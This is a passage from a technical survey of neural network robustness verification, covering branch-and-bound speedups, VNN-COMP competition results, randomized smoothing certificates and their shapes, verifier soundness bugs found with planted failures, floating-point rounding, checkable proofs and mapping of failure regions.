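BMiner estimates how many splits it will take to make the bound positive. If the bound is −1 for the whole problem and −0.6 after four splits, a straight line through these values reaches zero after ten splits. The program therefore makes several splits at once and computes the resulting bound. It then corrects its estimate and uses binary search to find the first positive bound on the path. It must still check the other half of each split along the path.

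Binary search relies on the bound switching from negative to positive only once along a path. This does not always happen, because the bound can fall when α,β-CROWN readjusts its slopes after a split. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell on 97 to 99 per cent of the paths for four of their five networks, and on 72 per cent for the fifth. A fall can slow BMiner but cannot make a proof wrong, because the program accepts a subproblem as safe only after computing a positive bound for it.

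On the 500 problems, BMiner took between 17.0 and 29.2 per cent less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. At best it was 44.7 per cent faster, and at worst 16.7 per cent slower. It proved 373 problems safe, nine more than α,β-CROWN. A simpler version, which doubles the size of its jumps without estimating where the bound will turn positive, reduced the time by only about 4 per cent. These gains are useful, but they do not change how running time grows with the number of unsettled ReLUs, and a few extra ones can cancel out a saving of 30 per cent.

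### What current verifiers can prove

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on common problems and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95 per cent. However, 1,080 of those problems came from safeNLP, a text benchmark with very small networks. Its results on individual benchmarks vary more:

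| Benchmark | Inputs that can vary | Network parameters | Proved safe | Failure found | Share solved, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100 |
| VGGNet16 | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5 |
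| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how difficult it is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only 18 verification problems, and some of them let just one pixel change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they are difficult because they contain softmax and other nonlinear operations, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

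These shares also depend on how the problems were chosen. The α,β-CROWN developers proposed the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks, and they left out images that simple linear relaxation could already prove safe, so the share for ordinary images would be higher. For the transformers, they also removed almost every image on which a strong attack succeeded. That leaves 75 cases in which the attack found no failure with pixel changes of at most 1/255, but α,β-CROWN did not prove within the time limit that none existed.

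In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a larger competition, with 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems from 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then linear relaxation but never splits a problem, came ninth.

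VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, was still the largest network in 2026, but a new specification language let the organisers pose a wider range of problems. These could involve several networks at once or several runs of the same network, such as checking whether an output always rises when an input does.

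## Randomized smoothing and the shape of certified regions

Verifiers try to prove properties of an existing network, but they often fail on large ones. Randomized smoothing instead uses the network to build a new classifier, whose robustness can be certified by counting the labels the network assigns to noisy copies of an input. The method only needs to run the network, so it works with any size or architecture. The certified regions are usually balls, and averaging over the noise also changes the shape of the decision regions.

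### A vote among noisy copies

To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise in each coordinate is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how far x can move before the winning label might change.

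Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives the correct one to a fraction p of the noisy copies of an input, with p above 1/2. Changing the input by δ shifts every copy by δ. The smoothed prediction stays correct if the network still gives the correct label to more than half of the shifted copies. Since we know only p, the guarantee has to hold for the worst network with that p.

The worst network gives the wrong label wherever the moved cloud is densest compared with the original one. That is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, makes this exact.) Let Φ(z) be the probability that a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. To leave a share p on the correct side, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The change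 brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 size of δ, so the correct label's share becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is more than 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is 1.163. After a change of length 1, at least Φ(0.326), or 63 per cent, of the noisy copies still get the correct label. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.163 could shift every value by about five steps on the 8-bit scale. With more than two labels, the formula still holds if we count all the wrong labels as one.

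### A guarantee for a different classifier

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p. The procedure has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning a radius that is too large. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get that label, the bound on p is about 0.989, which reduces the radius in the example from 1.163 to about 1.145. If all 100,000 get it, the bound is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take at least 24 million copies.

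The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. In the running example with σ = 0.5, noise around the unchanged input lands in the diamond about 3 per cent of the time, which gives a certified radius of 0.94. The original network's robust radius is 0.3, and the certified disc contains the whole diamond, where that network is always wrong. The smoothed classifier is correct there because even noise around the centre of the diamond lands inside it only 5 per cent of the time.

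### Small regions disappear

In the running example, the failure disappears from the smoothed classifier once σ exceeds about 0.134. Averaging treats both labels alike, so a diamond of correct predictions surrounded by wrong ones would disappear at the same noise level.

The effect is much stronger in high dimensions, where noise has a typical length of σ√d. Even at the centre of a ball of radius r, most noisy samples land outside the ball once σ exceeds about r/√d. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that with c labels, a region that fits inside such a ball vanishes if σ exceeds r√(c/d). In the paper's calculations for two labels and a ball of radius 1, the exact threshold is σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and 0.141 in fifty. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the threshold is about 0.018.

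An isolated pocket of failures inside an ℓ∞ box of half-width ε fits in a ball of radius ε√d, so smoothing removes it once σ exceeds about ε, unless the noise also lands in other failures. A common choice of ε is 8/255, about 0.031, while experiments rarely use σ below 0.12. Smoothing therefore removes almost any such pocket, and a smoothing certificate is no evidence about whether the original network has one.

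Smoothing can also eliminate large regions. All legal CIFAR-10 images fit in a ball of radius √d/2. If a label's region also stayed inside this ball, no image could have a certificate for that label once σ exceeded about 0.5. Researchers have certified images with σ = 1, so their networks' regions must extend well beyond legal pixel values.

Smoothing removes the tip of a region that extends to infinity but narrows to a point. For example, if the correct region is a quarter of the plane, noise centered on its corner lands inside only a quarter of the time. With two labels, the tip of the smoothed region lies 0.77σ further in along the diagonal. For the corresponding corner in three dimensions, the tip moves in by 1.42σ. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the tip of a cone moves inward in proportion to σ if the cone is narrow enough. With the input dimension and ten labels of CIFAR-10, a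 half-angle of less than 83 degrees is narrow enough. With two labels, this happens to every cone narrower than a half-space.

These theorems measure a region by its smallest enclosing ball or its furthest tip. By that measure a region can shrink even as it fills in holes, and the theorems don't show how much a trained network loses. The experiments show that some labels suffer far more than others. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, accuracy was 98 per cent for one label and zero for most of the others. Training on noisy images helps, but the gap still doubles between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1. At σ = 3 it is narrower again, because accuracy on the best label has fallen even further than accuracy on the worst:

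| σ | Accuracy on the worst label, per cent | Accuracy on the best label, per cent | Mean certified radius, correct images | Mean certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In the last column, wrong predictions have radius zero, so beyond a certain σ the loss of accuracy outweighs the larger radii. Shrinking regions would explain the gap between labels, but another possible explanation is that noise hides the details of a cat more than those of a ship.

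### Why the certificate is a ball

Cohen and colleagues show that for every change to the input longer than R, some network with the same p would give a smoothed classifier whose label changes. The value of p alone therefore cannot certify a region that extends beyond the ball of radius R.

The true robust region can be far larger than the certified one. Suppose a network with two inputs is correct wherever δ₁ lies between −1 and 1, regardless of δ₂. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier is correct on almost exactly the same infinitely long strip. At the centre of the strip, p is 0.954, so the certificate covers only a disc of radius 0.845.

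More information about the label shares gives a larger certificate. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the gradient of p, which measures how the share changes as the input moves. The certified region then extends furthest in the direction where p rises and least in the opposite direction. The radius hardly improves for ordinary ℓ2 changes, but it improves substantially for changes to only the red values of an image.

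They also prove that, with Gaussian noise, the smoothed classifier's derivatives of every order at x determine it everywhere. In principle, we could therefore recover the exact region where more than half of the noisy copies get the correct label, whatever the region's shape. In practice, even estimating every entry of the gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, so they estimate only the gradient's overall size.

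### Stretching the noise

Changes of equal size to an image can differ greatly in their effect. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) alter a photograph of a rose hip in several ways with the same ℓ∞ size. The photograph still shows a rose hip after motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but another change turns it into a picture of something else. This example concerns the picture's content rather than a network's prediction, but a network's decision boundary can also be much closer to an input in some directions than in others.

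A certificate can follow such differences if the noise does. Suppose coordinate i receives noise with standard deviation σᵢ. Dividing each coordinate by its σᵢ turns this into ordinary smoothing with σ = 1, so the prediction is safe whenever

√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified region is an ellipsoid whose half-length along axis i is σᵢΦ⁻¹(p). With two coordinates, σ₁ = 0.1, σ₂ = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the half-lengths are 0.23 and 0.93. The largest disc inside this ellipse has radius 0.23, but the ellipse has the same area as a disc of radius 0.47.

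Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, call the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's half-lengths the proxy radius. A larger proxy radius means a larger volume. For each input, their method starts from the single noise level that gives the largest certified ball. It then adjusts every σᵢ over 100 gradient steps to increase the proxy radius, while trying to keep that ball inside the ellipsoid. A version for ℓ1 changes, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes, uses noise spread evenly over a box and certifies a stretched diamond.

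On CIFAR-10, with networks trained as in the 2019 work, the average certified radius was 0.72 with one fixed noise level and 1.12 with the best uniform noise for each input. ANCER raised it to 1.45, with an average proxy radius of 1.77. For ℓ1 changes on ImageNet, the average radius rose only from 0.729 to 0.730, while the average proxy radius doubled to 1.51. Stretching the region there gained almost nothing against an attacker who picks the weakest direction, but it certified many more changes in other directions.

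### What volume measures

With 3,072 coordinates, a 1 per cent increase in proxy radius multiplies the volume by about 19 trillion.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, increase the volume of the certified region by discarding directions in input space. They keep the 450 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, remove the image's components in the other 2,622, and apply smoothing to what is left. Changes in the removed directions, however large, then have no effect on the prediction. The certified region is a cylinder that is unbounded in those directions and has a ball as its cross-section in the 450 that remain.

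The table compares median volumes on CIFAR-10, as shares of the cube of all legal images:

| Certificate | Accuracy without changes, per cent | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 87.8 | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
| ANCER ellipsoid | 87.4 | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ |
| Cylinder | 85.8 | at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |

The median ball has a radius of about 0.5, and even the cylinder covers a negligible share of the cube. The cylinder's cross-section has about the same radius as an ordinary smoothing certificate, so its extra volume comes from the discarded directions.

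That extra volume still has practical value, because ordinary networks are vulnerable in directions that carry almost no information about the image. Pfrommer and colleagues restricted PGD to directions that account for the last 1 per cent of the variation in CIFAR-10. The restricted attack succeeded about as often as unrestricted PGD when its pixel changes were about four times as large.

### Holes and second pieces

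Balls, ellipsoids and cylinders are all convex, and so is the region certified using p and its gradient. If a convex region contains two points on directly opposite sides of a failure, it also contains the straight line between them, which passes through the failure. A convex certified region must therefore stop short of the failure or pass to one side of it.

In the running example, the largest safe disc around the unchanged input covers 7 per cent of B, and the largest safe ellipse with the same centre covers 24 per cent. As before, no safe convex shape covers more than 65 per cent. The ellipse also leaves safe space uncovered on the left, because it is symmetric about its centre and has to stop at −0.3 as well as at 0.3.

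A convex certificate that contains the unchanged input also cannot include any part of a second, separate piece of the safe region, because it would then contain some of the failures between them. Covering both pieces takes several certificates with different centres, or a union of polytopes. For smoothing, these certificates must all use the same noise, because changing the noise changes the classifier.

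### The limit for ℓ∞ changes

The corners of an ℓ∞ box of half-width h lie at an ℓ2 distance of h√d from its centre, so the largest such box inside a certified ball of radius R has half-width R/√d. For R = 1.163, this is 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. On an ImageNet input with 150,528 values it is 0.76/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit pixel value. Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the noise level σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel.

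Choosing another kind of noise does not remove the problem. In their higher-order paper, Mohapatra and colleagues cite three results from 2020 showing that, for ℓ∞ changes to inputs of dimension d, a smoothed classifier can't keep both high accuracy and a certified radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d. They point out that these limits apply only to methods that use the share of noisy copies given each label but not the derivatives of those shares. Their own method also uses the gradient, but for ℓ∞ changes it must estimate the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is hard in high dimensions. Even with 4 million noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image, the gain was small.

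Higher resolution does not necessarily shrink the certified ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise. If a photograph has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The ℓ2 radius and √d then both grow fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius, which is their ratio, stays the same.

### High scores from noise fitted to each image

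*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher certified accuracy. For each image, a small neural network sets a noise level for every pixel value and a fixed offset to add to the image. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method labels correctly and certifies at a given ℓ2 radius. The second row gives the best result at each radius among the methods in the paper's comparison that do not tailor the noise to each input.

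| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | CIFAR-10, radius 2 | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 43 | 22 | 7 | 37 | 19 |
| Best without tailored noise | 66 | 44 | 22 | 48 | 31 |
| Eiras and colleagues, best result | 77 | 53 | 17 | 62 | 44 |
| Hong and colleagues | 81 | 77 | 68 | 58 | 50 |

For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues report 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the better of two earlier methods.

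When noise is tailored to each input, the certificate may not cover the classifier that is actually used. The proof assumes the same noise before and after the attack, but a program that receives an altered image would use noise tailored to that image. To address this, ANCER stores the regions it has already certified and checks new inputs against them. Pfrommer and colleagues object that its predictions then depend on the order in which inputs arrive.

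Hong and colleagues fix the noise using the clean image and argue that this makes such a memory unnecessary. Their theorem holds for a classifier whose noise is fixed in advance, but someone defending against an attack never sees the clean image. The offset makes this problem more serious. A network that classified the clean image as a cat could produce an offset that moved the image deep into the "cat" region, where almost every noisy copy would keep the label. The certified radius would then be close to 3.8 times the smallest noise level, even if a tiny change to the image would have made the network produce a different offset. Hong and colleagues report that their network produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise.

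Their results for a noise pattern learned once for the whole dataset avoid this problem because the pattern is the same for every input. Compared with uniform noise, it increased the certified radii only modestly but the certified volumes much more.

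## How much an unsuccessful attack or a passed verification shows

Unlike smoothing certificates, attacks and verifiers apply to the original network, but their results can still mislead. An attack may miss a failure. A bug may cause a verifier to report an unsafe network as safe. A verifier may also prove a property in exact arithmetic that does not hold in the rounded arithmetic computers use.

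### A pocket with no slope around it

The margin in the running example slopes down towards the diamond from every side. The following margin has its lowest point in the same place but is flat almost everywhere else:

g(δ) = 0.3 − ReLU(0.5 − 10s), where s = |δ₁ − 0.5| + |δ₂|

The margin is 0.3 wherever s is at least 0.05. It drops steeply closer to (0.5, 0), and the prediction fails where s is at most 0.02. A gradient search that starts where the margin is flat never moves.

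The steep part fills 1/800 of B, so 1,000 random starts have about a 71 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. With ten coordinates and a pocket of the same form, the steep part fills about 3 parts in 10²⁰ of B, so random restarts have almost no chance of hitting it.

### How often a search misses a failure

The 2026 verification competition gives some idea of how often this happens. SuperSimple, the program that never splits a problem, searches with PGD before it attempts a proof. On four of the benchmarks below, other verifiers settled every problem, so Ladner and colleagues' results show exactly how many failures SuperSimple's search missed, while on SoundnessBench they show only the minimum number.

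| Benchmark | Searches that found a failure | Searches that found nothing | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (text) | 662 | 418 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 29 | 121 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 38 | 148 | 9 |
| SAT ReLU | 34 | 66 | 16 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 60 | at least 45 |

On the text and malware networks, an unsuccessful search was as reliable as a proof. On ACAS Xu, 6 per cent of the unsuccessful searches missed a failure, although those networks have only five inputs. Researchers designed the last two benchmarks to test verifiers, so their much higher rates of missed failures don't indicate the rates for ordinary networks.

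A stronger attack might have missed fewer failures. We can't calculate the miss rate for large image networks, because verifiers leave too many problems unsolved.

### Verifiers tested on planted failures

When attacks find nothing and only one verifier reports a proof, there is no other result to check the proof against. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers in this situation. They planted ten failures in each of 26 small networks, including fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs, with 10 to 75 inputs. They then ran AutoAttack and a PGD search with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps. The attacks found failures in 54 of the resulting 260 problems, and the benchmark keeps the other 206. It also contains 260 problems without planted failures, so developers cannot assume every problem has one.

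Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, some in two versions, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem:

| Verifier | Planted failures tested | Wrongly reported safe | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 | Average pooling |
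| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | Tanh, transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | None |

An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, whose code was correct only when the window moved by exactly its own width. For other networks with these layers, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug. Because the two verifiers shared this code, their agreement would not have been independent confirmation. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program works with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but the exact cause is unknown.

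Passing this test is weak evidence that a verifier is correct. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it didn't find any of the planted failures either. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug discarded a random share of the new subproblems in each round of branch and bound. On the four networks they tried, it caused no false proofs until that share reached 38 to 45 per cent, depending on the network and verifier.

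### What the planted failures have in common

The planted failures lie close to correct predictions. In a network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the nearest correct prediction that PGD could find was on average 0.00026 away in ℓ∞ distance. If a failure region were a cube with that half-width, a random change in B would land in it with probability about 10⁻⁸². The real regions may extend further in some directions. Each planted change lies near a corner of B, so its failure region may touch the edge. The results therefore do not show whether any region is enclosed.

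The benchmark also cannot show how common such pockets are in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained its networks specifically to contain them, using random inputs with random labels. Attacks found no failures in the 260 problems without planted ones, but verifiers could not settle many of them. Excluding results that the bugs put in doubt, no verifier proved more than 48 per cent of these problems safe for any convolutional or transformer design, so unplanned pockets could exist in the rest.

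Verifiers have become better at finding planted failures. In the original tests, verifiers found no planted failures in 42 of the 61 combinations of verifier version and network design. The 2026 competition used a new version of the benchmark with two networks and 60 problems. α,β-CROWN found failures in 45 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck in 39, while SuperSimple's PGD search found none.

### A perfect score that was wrong

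In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers was safe. No other program found a counterexample, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems in which a strong attack succeeded. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external solver.

On SoundnessBench's transformers, the same version of Marabou wrongly reported 19 of the 20 problems with planted failures as safe. It also reported all 20 problems without planted failures as safe, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could not prove any of them. Without the planted failures, Marabou would have looked like the best verifier.

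The competition's scoring still cannot detect this kind of error. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the correct answers are generally unknown, so when verifiers disagree, the one that reports a failure has to produce an input that shows it. A false proof therefore earns full points if nobody finds a failure.

In 2026, a program called ACT reported that all 200 problems in the vision transformer benchmark were safe and ranked first. α,β-CROWN proved 123 safe, and no program found a failure. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but we can't tell from its score. On two other benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues count ten answers by ACT that were wrong or lacked a valid example of a failure to support them.

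### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a statement about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, if it keeps three significant digits, repeatedly adding 0.004 to 1.00 always gives 1.00, but adding 0.004 to 0.004 first and then adding the sum to 1.00 gives 1.01.

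Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to x/(|x| + 1). Its exact value never falls as x rises, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

Such errors are tiny, but they matter when the margin is close to zero, and they can build up over many layers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a verifier that is sound in theory can still give a guarantee that fails for the deployed network.

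One remedy is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11 per cent, wrong on 3 per cent and inconclusive on the rest, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Most of them have improved considerably since an earlier version of the benchmark came out in 2023.

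### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. In the method that Isac and colleagues build on, a proof of safety is a copy of the verifier's search tree, and each branch ends in a short calculation showing that no failure can occur there.

The earlier margin k(t) = ReLU(2t) − ReLU(t) + 0.1 splits into two branches at t = 0. The two neurons output a = ReLU(2t) and b = ReLU(t), so a failure means a − b + 0.1 ≤ 0.

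- If t is at least 0, then 2t − a = 0, b − t = 0 and −t ≤ 0. Adding these to the failure condition cancels every variable and leaves 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false.
- If t is negative, then a and b are both 0, and the failure condition itself becomes 0.1 ≤ 0.

The checker only has to confirm that the two branches cover every t and that the sums are right. The check does not depend on how the verifier found them. In general, each condition may need a multiplier before the addition. Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the conditions in a branch have no solution. Because the checker only adds and multiplies, it can use exact fractions and avoid rounding.

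These proofs can be enormous because the tree may have a huge number of branches and the verifier stores many intermediate bounds. Isac and colleagues trace which bounds each contradiction uses and delete the others. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but it made the verifier 7 to 20 per cent slower.

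The checker could also contain bugs, but it is small enough to prove correct, and researchers have done this for one checker using the theorem prover Imandra. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) applies the same idea to the component of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides up the input set. A mistake in this component could leave some of B unexamined, as the deliberately discarded subproblems did.

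Few verifiers produce proofs so far. The competition's organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal, so its 2026 rankings still rest largely on proofs that nobody has checked independently. Even a checked proof usually applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not show that the same property holds for the deployed program.

### Leaving room for rounding error

To close that gap, a verifier can require the lower bound on the margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, not just zero. If rounding can change the deployed network's margin by at most 0.0001, a proven lower bound of 0.05 is large enough, but 0.00001 is not. Calculating the largest error requires knowing the precision and order of operations on the final hardware. Manino and colleagues point out that standard files for exchanging networks do not contain enough of this information.

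The verifier's own calculations need similar care, because rounding a lower bound up can make it invalid. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for this when it runs on a CPU.

Rounding also affects what counts as a failure. Earlier competitions accepted failures that slightly broke the problem's limits, so both answers could count as correct when one verifier proved the original problem safe and another found a failure just outside it. Since 2026, the failing input must lie exactly within B, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the network software. If the outputs fall short of a failure by no more than 0.0001, the program that reported it still earns its points, but the result does not count against a verifier that proved the problem safe. For inputs extremely close to the decision boundary, the answer can still depend on which software runs the network.

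## Measuring and mapping the whole failure set

Attacks and verifiers both test whether a perturbation set B contains a failure. Even a reliable answer doesn't show how much of B fails, where the failures lie or how many separate pieces they form. A network that fails on one perturbation in a million gets the same result as one that fails on half of them.

In the running example, failures fill 2 per cent of B. If we test 100 changes drawn uniformly at random from the square, each has a 98 per cent chance of missing the diamond, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. A sample without failures therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of B that failures fill. If n random changes all leave the prediction correct, we can be 95 per cent confident that this share is at most about 3/n, which is 3 per cent for 100 changes.

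Now add a second, smaller diamond of failures, where |δ₁ + 0.5| + |δ₂ − 0.5| is at most 0.1. The table shows what happens if retraining then removes one of the two:

| Failures in B | Share of B | ℓ∞ robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| Both diamonds | 2.5 per cent | 0.3 |
| Large diamond only | 2 per cent | 0.3 |
| Small diamond only | 0.5 per cent | 0.45 |

Removing the large diamond eliminates four fifths of the failures but raises the radius only to 0.45, because the small diamond contains the point (−0.45, 0.45). Removing the small diamond leaves the radius unchanged. You can't tell from either the failure rate or the radius how many pieces there are. In the plane, a sample of 1,000 changes would contain about 20 failures in one cluster and 5 in another. For an image, a sample that size may contain no failures, even when one lies very close to the input.

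### Close to the input but almost impossible to hit

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain this with a simple model. They assume that the decision boundary is flat near the input and lies at distance r from it. If we draw a change evenly from a ball of radius R around the input, with R at least r, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

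½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

When R is twice r, about 20 per cent of a disc in the plane lies beyond the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the corresponding fraction of the ball is less than 1 in 10¹⁹². Even when R is ten times r, that fraction is at most about 1 in 10 million.

The failure region in this model fills half of the input space, but random changes miss it because only about 1/√d of their length points towards the boundary.

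Sutton and colleagues tested networks that each distinguish two CIFAR-10 labels. In the median case, a gradient attack fooled the network on 90 per cent of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each image the attack had worked on. When the changes were up to five times as long as the successful attack, at least one fooled the network on only 2.6 per cent of these images. At up to ten times the length, the figure was 41 per cent. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose inputs have 49 times as many coordinates, the figure at up to ten times the length was 2.5 per cent.

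The CIFAR-10 failures are still much more common than the flat model predicts. At ten times the length, the model predicts that 2,000 changes would produce a failure for at most about 1 vulnerable image in 5,000. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single direction, so the nearest failure may be closer than the one it found. A flat boundary at little more than 0.6 times the attack's distance would produce the 41 per cent. Curved boundaries and other nearby failures could also contribute.

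The theorem fixes the total length of the change. If the noise instead moves every pixel value by a typical amount σ, its total length grows with √d, and the probability of crossing a flat boundary at distance r is about Φ(−r/σ) in any dimension. Random noise in an ℓ∞ box behaves this way. Suppose the box has half-width 8/255, the boundary is 0.1 away in ℓ2 distance, and the shortest path to it changes all 3,072 pixel values equally. A random point in the box typically moves only 0.018 along this path, so about 2 in 100 million points are failures. The corner farthest in that direction is 1.74 away, which is 17 times as far as an attacker needs to go.

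### A bound for deep ReLU networks

Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, does not need a flat boundary. The theorem covers ReLU networks with two labels and n neurons in total. If a random change has ℓ2 length exactly R, the label stays the same with probability at least

1 − n e^(−a²d/(2R²))

where a is the distance from the input to the nearest wall between the polytopes on which the network is linear or its label constant. The network may have an enormous number of these polytopes, but each has at most n walls. To alter the label, a change must leave the input's own polytope and so cross one of those walls. The exponential term limits the probability of crossing any one wall, and multiplying by n covers them all.

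With 3,072 inputs, 10,000 neurons and changes ten times as long as a, the label stays the same at least 99.8 per cent of the time. With changes 13 times as long as a, the bound drops below zero and gives no information, which is a serious restriction. In the running example, the unchanged input lies on the wall δ₂ = 0, so a is zero and the theorem does not apply, even though the nearest failure is 0.3 away.

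Kůrková's work responds to a conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. This comparison can't be exact for a ReLU network and a box B, because the failure set is a finite union of polytopes that include their own boundaries. If such a set came arbitrarily close to every change in B, it would fill B.

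### Turning bounds into a map

When sampling finds too few failures to show where they lie, bounds on the margin can still divide B into parts that are certainly safe and parts that may fail. The robust region is the *preimage* of the correct label, which is the set of all changes in B for which the network predicts that label. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) fills as much of this set as it can with polytopes that contain no failures. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also computes polytopes that cover the whole set.

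Both methods start with linear relaxation's affine lower bound on the margin. A verifier needs only the bound's lowest value, but PREMAP keeps the whole function because the prediction is certainly correct wherever the function is positive. If there are several wrong labels, each has its own lower bound, and the changes for which all the bounds are positive form a polytope. Affine upper bounds on the correct label's lead over each wrong label give a polytope that contains every safe change, so every change outside it is certainly a failure.

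A single polytope is usually a poor map, so the program splits B and repeats the calculation on each part. In the running example with only the large diamond, two rounds of splitting give the exact answer:

| Parts of B | Polytopes proved safe | Share of B proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | Everything left of δ₁ = 0.3 | 65 per cent |
| Two, split at δ₁ = 0.5 | The same, and everything right of δ₁ = 0.7 | 80 per cent |
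| Four, split also at δ₂ = 0 | Four pentagons | 98 per cent |

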